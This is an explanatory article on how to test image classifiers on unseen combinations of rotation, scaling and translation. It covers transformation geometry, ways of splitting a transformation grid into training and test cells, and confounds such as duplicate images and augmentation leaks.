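# Testing image classifiers on unseen combinations of rotation, scaling and translation

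## What is an unseen combination of image transformations?

An image classifier is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns the name of what it shows. The same object can appear larger or smaller, tilted, or off to one side, depending on the camera's position and angle. To test whether a classifier still recognizes the object, researchers train it on some combinations of rotation, scaling and translation (a shift sideways, up or down) and test it on combinations missing from the training images. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, call these three arguably the most common transformations in computer vision. "Unseen combination" has a narrower meaning than "unusual picture", and defining it precisely requires a little plane geometry and a few terms from group theory, the mathematics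 of symmetry.

### One digit, rotated, shrunk and shifted

Take a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images 28 pixels on a side. Turn it by 30 degrees, shrink it to 0.85 of its size and move it 4 pixels to the right. If $x$ is the position of a speck of ink, measured from the centre of the image, the speck travels according to

$$x \to sRx + t, \qquad R = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{bmatrix}$$

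where $s$ is the scale factor, $R$ is the matrix that rotates by the angle $\theta$, and $t$ is the shift. A speck 10 pixels to the right of the centre, at (10, 0), first moves to (7.36, 4.25) under the rotation and shrinking, and the shift then carries it to (11.36, 4.25). (The y-axis points up here and positive angles run anticlockwise; image software often flips this.)

These maps are called similarity transforms. Four numbers specify each one: a scale, an angle and two components of shift. Similarity transforms preserve the angles between lines (Brown, *Planar Geometry*, lecture slides), so the 7 keeps its shape.

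The formula mixes a multiplication with an addition, which gets clumsy when several maps follow one another. The usual remedy is to write each point with a dummy third coordinate, as $(x, y, 1)$. In these *homogeneous coordinates* a single matrix does everything:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x' \\ y' \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} s\cos\theta & -s\sin\theta & t_x \\ s\sin\theta & s\cos\theta & t_y \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

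Replacing $sR$ with an arbitrary 2×2 matrix $A$ gives an *affine map*, $x \to Ax + t$, which has six free parameters instead of four. An affine map keeps parallel lines parallel but may slant the digit, stretch it in one direction only, or mirror it. Affine maps include the similarities, and the similarities include the rigid motions, which rotate and shift the digit without changing its size (see the table in Wadenbäck, 2021, *TSBB06 Multidimensional Signal Analysis*).

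### Why the order matters

To *compose* two maps is to apply one and then the other, which in homogeneous coordinates means multiplying their matrices. Writing out the composition of two similarities shows where order comes in. If the map with $s_1, R_1, t_1$ acts first and the map with $s_2, R_2, t_2$ acts second, then

$$x \to s_2R_2(s_1R_1x + t_1) + t_2 = s_1s_2\,R_2R_1x + (s_2R_2t_1 + t_2).$$

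When one map is applied after another, their scales multiply and their angles add, regardless of order. The combined shift can depend on the order, because the second map also rotates and scales the first map's shift.

The order of a rotation and a translation can change the result. Suppose the point (1, 0) is rotated by 90 degrees about the origin and shifted 2 to the right. Rotating first moves it to (0, 1), and the shift then moves it to (2, 1). Shifting first moves it to (3, 0), and the rotation then moves it to (0, 3). If the shift is replaced with a halving of size about the same origin, the point goes through (0, 1) when rotated first and (0.5, 0) when halved first, but ends at (0, 0.5) either way. The order of a rotation $R$ and a uniform scaling $s$ about the same origin never matters, because $s$ is a number and so $sR = Rs$. The order can matter if the scaling is not uniform. Halving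 only the horizontal coordinate gives (0, 0.5) if it comes before the rotation and (0, 1) if it comes after.

The rotation and scaling should also share a centre. Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, points out that rotating or scaling about a point other than the middle of the image adds a translation, which can move part of the digit out of the frame. He keeps the central pixel fixed and applies the steps in a set order, with translation first and rotation last. The University of Washington's *Geometric Transformations* slides use the opposite convention for similarities, with scaling first and translation last, as in $sRx + t$.

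Both conventions are legitimate, but they attach different images to the same settings. With 30 degrees, scale 0.85 and a shift of 4 pixels to the right, the middle of the 7 lands at (4, 0) when the shift comes last. When the shift comes first, it lands at about (2.94, 1.70). A description of a test that gives the three values without the order leaves the image undetermined. (The converse happens too, with different recipes producing identical images, and a fair test has to control for it.)

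### Groups and orbits

A *group* is a set with an operation that combines any two of its members into another member of the set. The operation must be associative, one member (the identity) must leave every member it is combined with unchanged, and each member must have an inverse that undoes it. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) gives the example of the four rotations of a square by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Two quarter turns make a half turn, the rotation by 0 degrees is the identity, and a rotation by 270 degrees undoes a rotation by 90. Similarities with a positive scale also form a group. The inverse of $x \to sRx + t$ subtracts the shift, reverses the rotation and divides by the scale: $x \to \frac{1}{s}R^{-1}(x - t)$.

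The settings chosen in an experiment rarely form a group. Rotations between −90 and 90 degrees don't, for example, because two rotations of 60 degrees make one of 120. The group also describes an ideal plane, which a grid of pixels follows only approximately. A digit that is shrunk and then enlarged again, for instance, comes back a little blurred. Transformed points usually land between pixels, so the software has to interpolate, and it must also fill in any parts of the new image that come from outside the old one (Barbany Mayor uses black).

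The *orbit* of an image is the set of all versions of it that the transformations in a group can produce. The orbit of a portrait under the four quarter turns contains four pictures. The orbit of the handwritten 7 under all similarities contains that 7 at every angle, size and position. This orbit is infinite, so the experimenter samples it by choosing some angles, scales and shifts and listing all their combinations in a table, the *transformation grid*. Each combination, such as 30 degrees with scale 0.85 and a shift of 4 pixels, is a *cell*. Five angles, five scales and five shifts make 125 cells.

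### Invariance and equivariance

A function $f$ of an image $I$ is *invariant* to a group if no transformation $g$ in the group changes its output:

$$f(g \cdot I) = f(I).$$

It returns a single value for the whole orbit. *Equivariance* is a looser demand. The output may change, but only in a fixed and predictable way, so that for each $g$ there is a transformation $g'$ of the output with

$$f(g \cdot I) = g' \cdot f(I)$$

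for every image $I$. The two transformations need not resemble each other. Quiroga and colleagues give the example of a network layer in which rotating the input makes the pattern of activity slide sideways by a distance that depends on the angle. Invariance is then the special case in which $g'$ does nothing.

Whether invariance or equivariance is wanted depends on the task. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) contrasts classification with segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object. If the object moves, its class label should stay the same, but the pixel mask should move with it. A typical convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, combines both properties. In the idealised account, its filter layers keep track of position (equivariance to shifts), and the network then pools their output over all positions (invariance to shifts).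 This design handles translation, but not rotation or scaling.

Invariance alone does not make a classifier useful, since a program that answers "7" to every image is invariant to every transformation. Experimenters therefore mostly measure accuracy on transformed images, which requires the answer to be both stable and correct.

### When a classifier should not ignore a transformation

The case for ignoring position, size and tilt assumes that the correct label is the same for every image in the orbit. Handwritten digits are the standard counterexample, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. According to *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts* (2024), a 6 should count as a 6 within 90 degrees of upright in either direction and as a 9 beyond that, while a 7 remains a 7 at every angle. According to *RECON* (2025), a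 paper on discovering symmetries in data, a fully rotation-equivariant method maps a 6 and a 9 to equivalent representations, which makes them hard to tell apart in later stages of the network.

In *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, Romero and Lohit (2021) pair this example with that of an elephant, which appears upright or slightly tilted in photographs much more often than upside down. They conclude from both examples that a network should respect only some rotations. But the two differ in what counts as an error in a robustness test. An upside-down elephant is still an elephant, so a classifier that misnames it is wrong, whereas with the 6 a classifier is wrong if it ignores the rotation.

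Experimenters can avoid the problem by restricting the angles or dropping a class. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) rotate digits through the full circle and leave the 9s out of their dataset.

### Three ways for a test image to be new

The *training distribution* describes which images appear in training and how often, including their classes, handwriting, angles, sizes and positions. An ordinary test set consists of new images from the same distribution. The test is still in-distribution even if every 7 in it was written by someone whose handwriting was not in the training set. An image is *out-of-distribution* if it comes from a region that the training distribution barely covers or doesn't cover at all. Dinh and Deny use the term for situations that were rare in training, but for unseen combinations the relevant sense is the stricter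 one, absent from training. A transformed image can be absent from training in three ways.

The simplest kind is an *unseen value*, an angle, scale or shift that never occurs in training. Dinh and Deny divide the circle into ten steps of 36 degrees and train on the five angles from −72 to 72, so a 7 rotated by 108 degrees has an unseen value. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) separates interpolation, where the missing values lie between trained ones, from extrapolation, where they lie outside the trained range. A 7 at 15 degrees, after training at 0 and 30, is much less novel than a 7 at 108 degrees after training only up to 72.

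A *held-out combination* is a cell absent from training although each of its values occurs there in other cells. Suppose the training images include upright 7s at scale 0.85 and full-size 7s at 30 degrees, but no 7 that is both small and tilted. The small, tilted 7 is then a held-out combination: its scale is familiar and so is its angle. (There are several ways to choose which cells to leave out, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.)

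It may seem that a classifier which copes with rotation and copes with scaling must cope with both at once. For a classifier that is invariant in the full sense, this is true. Write $g_R$ for the rotation and $g_S$ for the scaling. Then

$$f(g_S \cdot g_R \cdot I) = f(g_R \cdot I) = f(I).$$

But the first equals sign applies the scaling rule to a picture that is already tilted, and the training images showed only that scaling preserves the label of an *upright* 7. A network could classify every training image correctly by learning small 7s and tilted 7s as two separate lists of cases, and neither list would determine how it classifies a 7 that is both small and tilted. Testing on held-out combinations therefore distinguishes a rule that applies to all images from one that applies only to the training images.

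The remaining kind of novelty concerns classes. Suppose the training set has 7s at every angle but 4s only upright, and the test set has a tilted 4. The angle appeared in training, and perhaps the whole cell did, but never with a 4. *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) describes a set-up of this type for position, in which the canvas is divided into nine square areas and each area contains only two classes of handwritten characters, so objects appear all over the canvas but no single class does. It is better to keep this case separate from held-out combinations of transformations, because it tests whether what a network learned about rotation from one class carries over to another. The tilted 4 could also be called a held-out combination if class were treated as a further axis of the transformation grid.

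Average accuracy over randomly transformed test images combines results from trained cells, held-out combinations, unseen values and unfamiliar pairings of class and cell, in proportions that depend on the ranges the tester chose. Two networks can both score 80 per cent even if one is right on 80 per cent of each kind of image, while the other is right on all of the four fifths of the images that match its training conditions and wrong on all the rest.

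## How can the combinations be divided into training and test sets?

An average over mixed test images doesn't show how well a classifier does on each kind, so the experimenter has to choose before training which cells of the transformation grid to include in the training set. A grid of 64 cells can be divided in about 18 billion billion ways, but researchers use only a handful of patterns. Even when two patterns leave out the same number of cells, the resulting tests can differ quite a lot in difficulty.

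A small grid is enough to show this. It has four angles, four scales and four shifts to the right, numbered from 0 to 3:

| Number | Angle | Scale | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 0 pixels |
| 1 | 15° | 0.85 | 2 pixels |
| 2 | 30° | 0.7 | 4 pixels |
| 3 | 45° | 0.55 | 6 pixels |

Each cell then has a three-number code for its angle, scale and shift, in that order. Cell 212 contains the 7 rotated by 30 degrees, scaled by 0.85 and shifted by 4 pixels, and cell 000 contains the untransformed digits. The drawing below shows four ways of dividing the 64 cells. Each 4×4 block represents one shift, with angles running down and scales running across. A # marks a training cell and a dot marks a test cell.

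```
                     shift 0   shift 1   shift 2   shift 3

Cross      angle 0    ####      #...      #...      #...
           angle 1    #...      ....      ....      ....
           angle 2    #...      ....      ....      ....
           angle 3    #...      ....      ....      ....

Balanced   angle 0    ##..      #..#      ..##      .##.
           angle 1    #..#      ..##      .##.      ##..
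           angle 2    ..##      .##.      ##..      #..#
           angle 3    .##.      ##..      #..#      ..##

Corner,    angle 0    ####      ####      ##..      ##..
c = 1      angle 1    ####      ####      ##..      ##..
           angle 2    ##..      ##..      ....      ....
           angle 3    ##..      ##..      ....      ....

Corner,    angle 0    ####      ####      ####      ####
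c = 2      angle 1    ####      ####      ####      ####
           angle 2    ####      ####      ##..      ##..
           angle 3    ####      ####      ##..      ##..
```

### The cross split

In a *cross split*, the network is trained on one transformation at a time and tested on two or more together. The 10 training cells are cell 000, three with only a rotation, three with only a scaling and three with only a shift. Of the 54 test cells, 27 combine two transformations and 27 combine all three. A training script that applies one randomly chosen transformation to each image produces this same pattern, even if unintentionally.

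Dinh and Deny use a two-factor version, with horizontal and vertical shifts as the factors. Their digits move in steps of 2 pixels and re-enter on the opposite side when they leave the frame, so each axis has 14 positions. The network trains on digits shifted along one axis only, and the test adds digits shifted along both. In their grid the zero shift sits in the middle and the trained cells form a cross. (In the drawing above zero sits at the edge, which leaves half of each arm.)

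The training set in the cross split covers only ten cells, less than a sixth of the grid, so a poor score might come from a lack of variety in training rather than from anything specific to combinations.

### Balanced and corner splits

With a *balanced split*, the network trains on far more cells, 32 of the 64, and is tested on the other 32. The experimenter adds up a cell's three digits and divides the sum by 4. Cells with remainder 0 or 1 go into the training set, and cells with remainder 2 or 3 go into the test set. For example, the digits of cell 212 add up to 5, which leaves remainder 1, so it is a training cell, while those of cell 213 add up to 6, which leaves remainder 2, so it is a test cell.

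Under this rule, each of the 48 possible pairs of values from two different factors (16 for each of the three pairings of factors) occurs in exactly two training cells. For example, an angle of 30 degrees and a scale of 0.85 have the digits 2 and 1, which add up to 3. Adding shift 1 gives a remainder of 0 and adding shift 2 gives a remainder of 1, so both of those cells are in the training set.

In a *corner split*, the experimenter divides each list of values into a lower part (here 0 and 1) and an upper part (2 and 3). The *similarity index*, *c*, is the maximum number of upper values a training cell may contain. With c = 1, the network trains on the 8 cells with no upper values and the 24 with exactly one, and is tested on the 32 with two or three. With c = 2, it trains on 56 cells and is tested on the 8 whose values are all upper.

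### Why two splits with 32 training cells differ in difficulty

The balanced split and the corner split with c = 1 have the same coverage, 32 of 64 cells. One way to compare them further is to find, for each test cell, the largest number of values it shares with any single training cell.

In the balanced split, every test cell shares two of its three values with at least one training cell. For example, test cell 213 has the same angle and scale as training cell 212. In the corner split, only some test cells have such a close match. Cell 221, which has two upper values, shares its angle and shift with training cell 211. Cell 222 has three upper values, and at least two of them must change to reach a training cell, so it shares at most one value with any training cell (200 or 211, for example). The corner split has 24 of the easier test cells, with two upper values, and 8 of the harder ones,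 with three.

| Design | Training cells | Test cells | Test cells sharing two values | Test cells sharing one value | Pairs of values never trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | 54 | 27 | 27 | 27 of 48 |
| Balanced | 32 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 of 48 |
| Corner, c = 1 | 32 | 32 | 24 | 8 | 12 of 48 |
| Corner, c = 2 | 56 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 of 48 |

The last column shows a difference between the splits that the count of shared values does not. Cell 221 matches a trained cell in two values, as every balanced test cell does, but no training image combines an angle of 30 degrees with a scale of 0.7. Every test cell of the c = 1 split contains at least one pair of values that never occurs together in training, while the test cells of the balanced split contain none.

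The splits also differ in how far the test cells are from the trained cells. Every test cell in the balanced split is one step from a trained cell, where a step is a move to the next value on one list (for example, 15 degrees or 2 pixels). In the corner split, cell 333 is four steps from the nearest trained cells, such as 311. A network that only interpolates between similar images is therefore much more likely to succeed on the balanced split.

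The corner split also makes upper values rarer than lower ones in training. With equally many images per cell, each upper value occurs in 4 training cells and each lower value in 12, so strong rotations appear a third as often as weak ones. Adding images to some cells can't fully correct this. With c = 1, no training image has more than one upper value, so upper values can make up at most a third of the values in the training images, averaged over the three factors. Part of the loss on a corner split may therefore come from rare values rather than new combinations.

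### The orthotopic procedure and its index c

The index c comes from Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. They wanted one recipe that would work for any dataset with known factors, and called it *orthotopic evaluation*, after the orthotope, a box in any number of dimensions. The recipe runs as follows:

1. List the factors, put the values of each in order, and choose a threshold for each. Values at or above the threshold are the upper ones.
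2. Choose c and list every set of c + 1 factors. (The comments in the published pseudocode speak of sets of c factors, but its formula has c + 1.)
3. Go through the sets in turn. For each set, ignore the other factors and remove from training every image whose values are upper in all c + 1 factors of the set.
4. Train on what is left and test on everything removed.

On the 64-cell grid with all thresholds at 2, c = 1 gives three sets of two factors. The first set, angle and scale, removes 16 cells. The second, angle and shift, also matches 16 cells, but 8 of them have already been removed, so it removes only 8 more. The third, scale and shift, removes another 8, for a total of 32. With c = 2, the only set contains all three factors and removes 8 cells.

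Behind the recipe is the same count of shared values as above. If there are $I$ factors and a test cell has $m$ upper values, with $m$ greater than $c$, its closest training cell can keep $c$ of the upper values and all $I - m$ of the lower ones. They share

$$\kappa = I - m + c$$

values. This is smallest when every value is upper ($m = I$), and then it equals c. So c is a minimum. A test with c = 1 guarantees that some test images share only one value with anything in training, but on the small grid three quarters of the test cells still share two. An average over all 32 cells mostly reflects the easier ones.

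Camposampiero and colleagues put much weight on the difference between c = 2 and c = 1. A network that has stored "30 degrees and scale 0.7" as a single pattern, without representing angle and size separately, can still succeed in the c = 2 test, because training included that pattern at small shifts and only the larger shift is new. In the c = 1 test, the pattern itself is missing from training. They call c = 1 *disentangled* compositional generalization and the range from 2 to $I - 1$ *entangled*. On this view, the balanced split belongs with the entangled cases because its training set contains every pair of values, so a good score on it does not show whether the network has separated the factors.

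Values of c can be compared fairly only when coverage is similar, and on the small grid c = 2 leaves far more cells for training than c = 1 does. Moving the thresholds can correct this. If all three are lowered to 1, the c = 2 split removes the 27 cells in which all three transformations are active. That leaves 37 for training, close to the 32 of the c = 1 split. Camposampiero and colleagues adjust the thresholds on each dataset, aiming to put about 60 per cent of the images in training. In Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn images of coloured solids standing in a room, the ten floor colours count as upper from number 7 onwards when c = 1, and from number 2 onwards when c = 4. They found that accuracy mostly fell as c decreased.

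The cross split is the corner split with the largest possible corner. It results from setting the thresholds to 1 while keeping c = 1, since a training cell may then contain at most one value other than 0.

The number and position of the boxes can also vary. If each network has only one box, defined over a single pair of factors, the procedure becomes what Camposampiero and colleagues call *pair-wise evaluation*. It removes fewer combinations (10 per cent of them in their experiments) but needs a separate network for each pair of factors, so six factors require 15 networks, while the orthotopic procedure needs only one.

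The box of held-out positions need not sit in a corner. In one test in *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) left out objects near the centre of the image, between 0.35 and 0.65 of the range both horizontally and vertically. Training positions surround this region, so interpolation may be enough to cover it. A similar problem arises with rotation because angles wrap around. With angles of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, 270 is next to 0, so the upper half of the list is not at the extreme of a range.

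In their published benchmark, Camposampiero and colleagues excluded orientation from the factors to be combined in Shapes3D and in dSprites, a set of black-and-white images of simple shapes that vary in size, position and angle. For dSprites, their stated reason is that orientation is ambiguous. Their procedure can be applied to rotation without change, but their scores on these two datasets do not measure performance on held-out combinations that include rotation.

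### Varying the coverage: the (n, k) design

The index c changes how close the test cells are to training while the coverage stays roughly fixed. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, do roughly the reverse. They take two factors with $n$ values each and let every value meet exactly $k$ values of the other factor in training. Value $i$ of one factor goes with values $i, i+1, \dots, i+k-1$ of the other, counting past the end of the list back to 0. Training therefore has $nk$ cells and the test has $n(n-k)$. For n = 4 and k = 2 this makes 8 of each:

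```
##..
.##.
..##
#..#
```

In the first drawing, each of the balanced split's four blocks is an (n, k) design with n = 4 and k = 2, up to a reflection. The band moves by one place from each shift to the next.

With only two factors, a test cell always shares exactly one value with its nearest training cells, for any n and k. The parameter k sets how many values of the other factor each value is paired with in training. If the factors are angle and scale and k = 1, every 30-degree digit in training has the same size, so a network that must name the angle could measure the size instead. At k = n − 1, each value is missing only one pairing. Raising k step by step shows how many combinations a network needs in training before it can handle the rest, which cannot be determined from a single split.

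Uselis and colleagues can also change the number of images without changing the number of cells, because all other factors vary freely inside each cell. In their example, 8 training cells, each showing the object at 8 positions and 12 rotations, give 768 different images. This lets them separate the effect of more images of familiar combinations from the effect of more combinations, which are usually treated together as "more data". They find that more combinations matter more. When n is smaller than the number of values available, they pick values spread evenly over the whole list, so that reducing n does not also narrow the range.

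The design also works for three factors, but it needs a rule like the balanced one. In a simple version for the 64-cell grid, a cell goes in the training set if the sum of its digits leaves a remainder below k when divided by 4. This gives 16, 32 or 48 training cells for k = 1, 2 or 3, and every pair of values from two different factors occurs in exactly k of them.

### Older names, and splits that hold out whole values

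Much of the literature takes its names for these splits from *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* by Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021). They asked whether autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then redraw it, could redraw combinations missing from training. They distinguished three conditions.

*Recombination-to-element* removes one combination of all the factors. dSprites has five factors (shape, size, angle and two coordinates), and Montero and colleagues divided each into three bins, which gives 243 combinations. They removed one of these, small ellipses in the bottom right corner at angles between 120 and 240 degrees. The corner split with c = 2 on the 64-cell grid is also of this type.

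*Recombination-to-range* removes from the training set every image with a certain combination of values for some of the factors, whatever the values of the others. One of their examples removes every image with a square in its right half, whatever the square's size, angle and vertical position. On the small grid, removing every cell with both an upper angle and an upper scale takes out 16 cells, four for each shift. The c = 1 corner split applies three such removals, one for each pair of factors.

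*Extrapolation* uses a *range split*, which holds out values rather than combinations. In one case, no shape appears in the right half of the image during training. In the notation of Camposampiero and colleagues, a range split corresponds to c = 0, where training allows no upper value. Applying it to all three factors of the small grid leaves 8 training cells and 56 test cells. A range split can also apply to a single factor. For example, Dinh and Deny train on shifts of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 pixels along one axis and test on other shifts.

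The count of shared values is misleading for range splits. If training leaves out only the two upper angles, each of the 32 test cells still matches a trained cell in scale and shift, so the split looks as mild as the balanced one even though the network was never trained on either angle. It therefore helps to check first that each value in the test occurs somewhere in training.

The same name can refer to different splits. Tonnaer, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations*, follows the set-up of Montero and colleagues, but his table of exclusions for recombination-to-element on dSprites has no condition on vertical position. Read literally, his table removes well over twice as many images as theirs. Comparing results under these names therefore requires comparing the cut-offs too.

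### Do all classes have the same missing cells?

The division can depend on the digit as well as the transformations. For example, the training set can leave out small, tilted images of every digit or only of the 7s. These two designs may look alike in a summary but test different things.

In a *class-shared* split all classes have the same training cells. Provided each class also has the same number of images in each of those cells, knowing the angle, size and position of a digit says nothing about which digit it is. For any class and any training cell,

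$$P(\text{class} \mid \text{cell}) = P(\text{class}).$$

A *class-dependent* split holds out pairings of a class with a transformation, so this equation fails. In the example where squares never appear on the right of the image, if the three shapes are equally common before the removal, squares make up a fifth of the remaining training images but none of those with the object on the right. The rule "an object on the right is not a square" therefore holds for every training image, but it is wrong for every test image because the test set consists of squares on the right.

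A classifier might fail such a test because it never learned to recognize a square regardless of position, or because it did learn this but also learned that position is a useful hint. Montero and colleagues report that the autoencoders usually drew the missing square in the correct position but as some other shape, such as an ellipse. This is consistent with the networks relying on what had appeared in each place. However, these networks had to redraw the picture, so the result does not carry over directly to a network that only names the object.

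The hint is much stronger in the nine-area set-up from *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs*, where position alone narrows the answer to two classes.

In class-dependent splits with rotation, some failures on a held-out pairing of shape and angle may be due to unfamiliar local detail. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports that a network did poorly at combining a shape with new rotations, and attributes this to the new local detail, such as edges and corners, that rotating a shape creates. The network succeeded when a new rotation changed only the overall arrangement of a shape and left the local detail the same.

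The orthotopic procedure can yield either design, depending on which factors it includes. Camposampiero and colleagues include shape as a factor. In their c = 1 split of Shapes3D, the last of the four shapes never appears in training with the last three colours of floor, wall or object, or with the last two sizes, so a network could use colour and size as evidence about shape. A cleaner test of whether a classifier recognizes objects under combined transformations would apply the procedure to angle, scale and shift alone and put every class into every training cell.

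### Must the network name the class or every factor?

Tasks also differ in what the network must predict. Dinh and Deny require only the digit. Uselis and colleagues require both labelled factors, for instance colour and shape, and average the two accuracies. Camposampiero and colleagues require all the factors they count as relevant, and score an image as correct only if all of them are right.

These scores are not interchangeable. If a network gets each of four factors right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right on about 66 per cent of images ($0.9^4$). A network can also score 66 per cent on this measure while recognising shape almost perfectly. Averaging accuracy across the factors can hide a failure, because accuracy can stay high on one factor while falling sharply on another, as Uselis and colleagues saw in their simplest tests.

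The two kinds of task also call for different representations. A network that only classifies the digit can be invariant to angle, size and position, meaning that it discards them. If it must also report the angle, it has to keep the angle and store it separately from the other factors. A perfectly invariant representation would allow perfect accuracy on the digit but only chance accuracy on the angle. So a network that fails a task covering every factor may still be robust in the ordinary sense of recognizing the object. A claim about recognition needs a separate figure for class accuracy.

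### Choosing a split to fit a claim

It is best to begin with the claim, because a split that suits one claim can be nearly irrelevant to another.

| Claim about the classifier | Suitable split |
|---|---|
| It learned each transformation separately and can handle them together | Cross |
| It can handle three values together once it has seen every pair of them | Balanced, or corner with c = 2 |
| It handles angle, scale and shift independently of one another | Corner with c = 1 |
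| It needs only a certain share of the combinations | (n, k) series with rising k |
| It copes with angles, sizes or shifts beyond those in training | Range |
| What it learned about rotation from some classes applies to the others | Class-dependent |

After that, the experimenter can proceed as follows.

1. Write down the factors, their values and the order in which the software applies the transformations. Draw the grid and mark the training cells.
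2. Check that every value occurs in training, unless the claim is about unseen values. Then count the pairs of values that never occur together, and for each test cell count the values it shares with its nearest training cell.
3. Unless the claim concerns transfer between classes, give all classes the same training cells and the same number of images in each.
4. Fix the total number of training images before comparing splits. With 9,600 images, a split with 32 training cells has 300 per cell and a cross split has 960.
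5. Set aside some images from the training cells for decisions such as when to stop training. Camposampiero and colleagues compared this with using a separate held-out combination for the purpose. The network chosen on familiar cells fell 9.26 percentage points short, on average, of the best test accuracy reached at any time during training, against 9.97 points for the network chosen on the held-out combination. Uselis and colleagues instead choose the network by its score on the test set itself. They do this deliberately, to give the networks every advantage, and it makes their accuracies an upper estimate of what an experimenter without access to the test cells would get.
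6. Decide in advance which groups of test cells to report separately. For the cross split these are the 27 cells with two transformations and the 27 with three, and for the corner split with c = 1 they are the 24 cells with two upper values and the 8 with three.

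## What must be controlled before a loss of accuracy is blamed on novelty?

Suppose a network scores 96 per cent on its training cells and 71 per cent on the held-out cells. The novelty of the held-out combinations may explain all of the 25-point drop or only part of it. Some held-out cells may contain images nearly identical to training images, which would make the drop understate the effect of novelty. Others may contain images that are hard for any network to classify because shrinking or cropping has destroyed part of the digit, which would make the drop overstate that effect. Random variation between training runs can also make the drop larger or smaller.

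### Different recipes for the same image

Applying the same operations in a different order can produce a different image, but different operations can also produce the same image. Shifting by $t$ and then rotating by $R$ sends a point $x$ to

$$R(x + t) = Rx + Rt,$$

and so does rotating first and then shifting by $Rt$. Take a rotation of 90 degrees anticlockwise and $t = (4, 0)$. Then $Rt = (0, 4)$, so "shift 4 pixels right, then rotate" is the same map as "rotate, then shift 4 pixels up". The point (1, 0) goes through (5, 0) in one case and (0, 1) in the other, and ends at (0, 5) in both. If the training script shifts before rotating and the test script rotates before shifting, a test image filed under a new combination can be an exact copy of a training image.

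A script that always uses the same order avoids this particular trap. The final matrix fixes the (positive) scale and the angle, and these in turn fix the shift. Duplicates can still arise in other ways:

- Angles repeat after a full turn, so −180 and 180 degrees are one value.
- If digits re-enter on the opposite side of a 28-pixel frame, a shift of 14 pixels to the left equals a shift of 14 pixels to the right.
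- Random augmentation may chain several operations, and a rotation of 15 degrees followed by one of 30 makes one of 45.
- If the grid allows different stretches in different directions, a quarter turn, a horizontal stretch and a quarter turn back make a vertical stretch.

The remedy is to compare final matrices instead of settings. Exact equality is too strict a test, because two maps that differ by a tenth of a pixel give nearly the same picture. A better measure is the largest distance between the places to which the two maps send the same point of the digit. For points within $r$ pixels of the centre, this distance is

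$$r\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2s_1s_2\cos(\theta_1 - \theta_2)} + |t_1 - t_2|,$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the shifts in the final matrices. With $r = 10$ and equal scales and shifts, a difference of 15 degrees moves some point by 2.6 pixels and a difference of 1 degree by less than 0.2. Cells less than about half a pixel apart are best treated as one cell.

The matrix should also include the true centre of rotation. If the software numbers the pixels of a 28-pixel row from 0 to 27, the middle is at 13.5, so a half turn about pixel 14 adds a hidden shift of one pixel along each axis.

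### Familiar pictures in unfamiliar cells

Different matrices can still produce the same picture if the object is symmetric. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn. dSprites contains squares, ellipses and hearts, so an angle missing from training may be new only for the hearts. Uselis and colleagues therefore kept only the hearts, and also made a new dataset, FSprites, from shapes without symmetries. Among handwritten digits, 0, 8 and a plain 1 look nearly the same upside down. If the grid contains half turns, these classes need a separate score.

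Handwriting adds transformations of its own. One writer's 1 stands upright and another's leans by 15 degrees, so an upright 1 from the 15-degree cell can look just like a leaning 1 from the 0-degree cell. If slant varied by 10 degrees to either side, the two cells would overlap between 5 and 10 degrees. The makers of MNIST scaled every digit to fit a box 20 pixels on a side, which removed much of the variation in size but left the slant. An experimenter can straighten the digits before applying the grid, space the angles more widely than the natural slant, or switch to computer-drawn objects. Photographs are harder to control, because the photographer has already chosen a distance, a position and a tilt. (With a network pretrained on images from the web, nobody may know which combinations it has already met.)

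A test image can also be too familiar. If the same handwritten 7 appears upright in training and tilted in the test, the network may classify it correctly by matching one person's pen strokes. The usual version of Rotated MNIST, a benchmark with a separate group of images for each angle, builds every group from the same 1,000 digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) count this reuse as a leak of test data, and they divided all the MNIST digits among the angles instead.

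For a transformation grid, I would reserve a set of source images for testing and render each one in every cell. Accuracy on the trained and held-out cells is then measured on the same handwriting, and only the transformations differ.

Standard augmentation can put held-out combinations back into the training set without anyone noticing. Training scripts for photographs often use *random resized cropping*, which cuts a piece of random size from a random place in the image and enlarges it to a standard size. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, show that this amounts to a particular combination of scaling and translation. By default the piece covers between 8 and 100 per cent of the image's area, so an object can be enlarged up to 12.5 times in area, or about 3.5 times in width. A training set meant to contain one size and one position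 then contains a broad range of both. The range of positions also depends on the size, because a smaller piece can come from more places in the image.

Switching augmentation off also lowers accuracy. Bouchacourt and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs. It reached 63.5 per cent accuracy without augmentation, about 68 with random sizes alone or random positions alone, and about 70 with random resized cropping. A network trained without augmentation to keep the held-out combinations out of its training data should therefore be compared only with other networks trained without augmentation.

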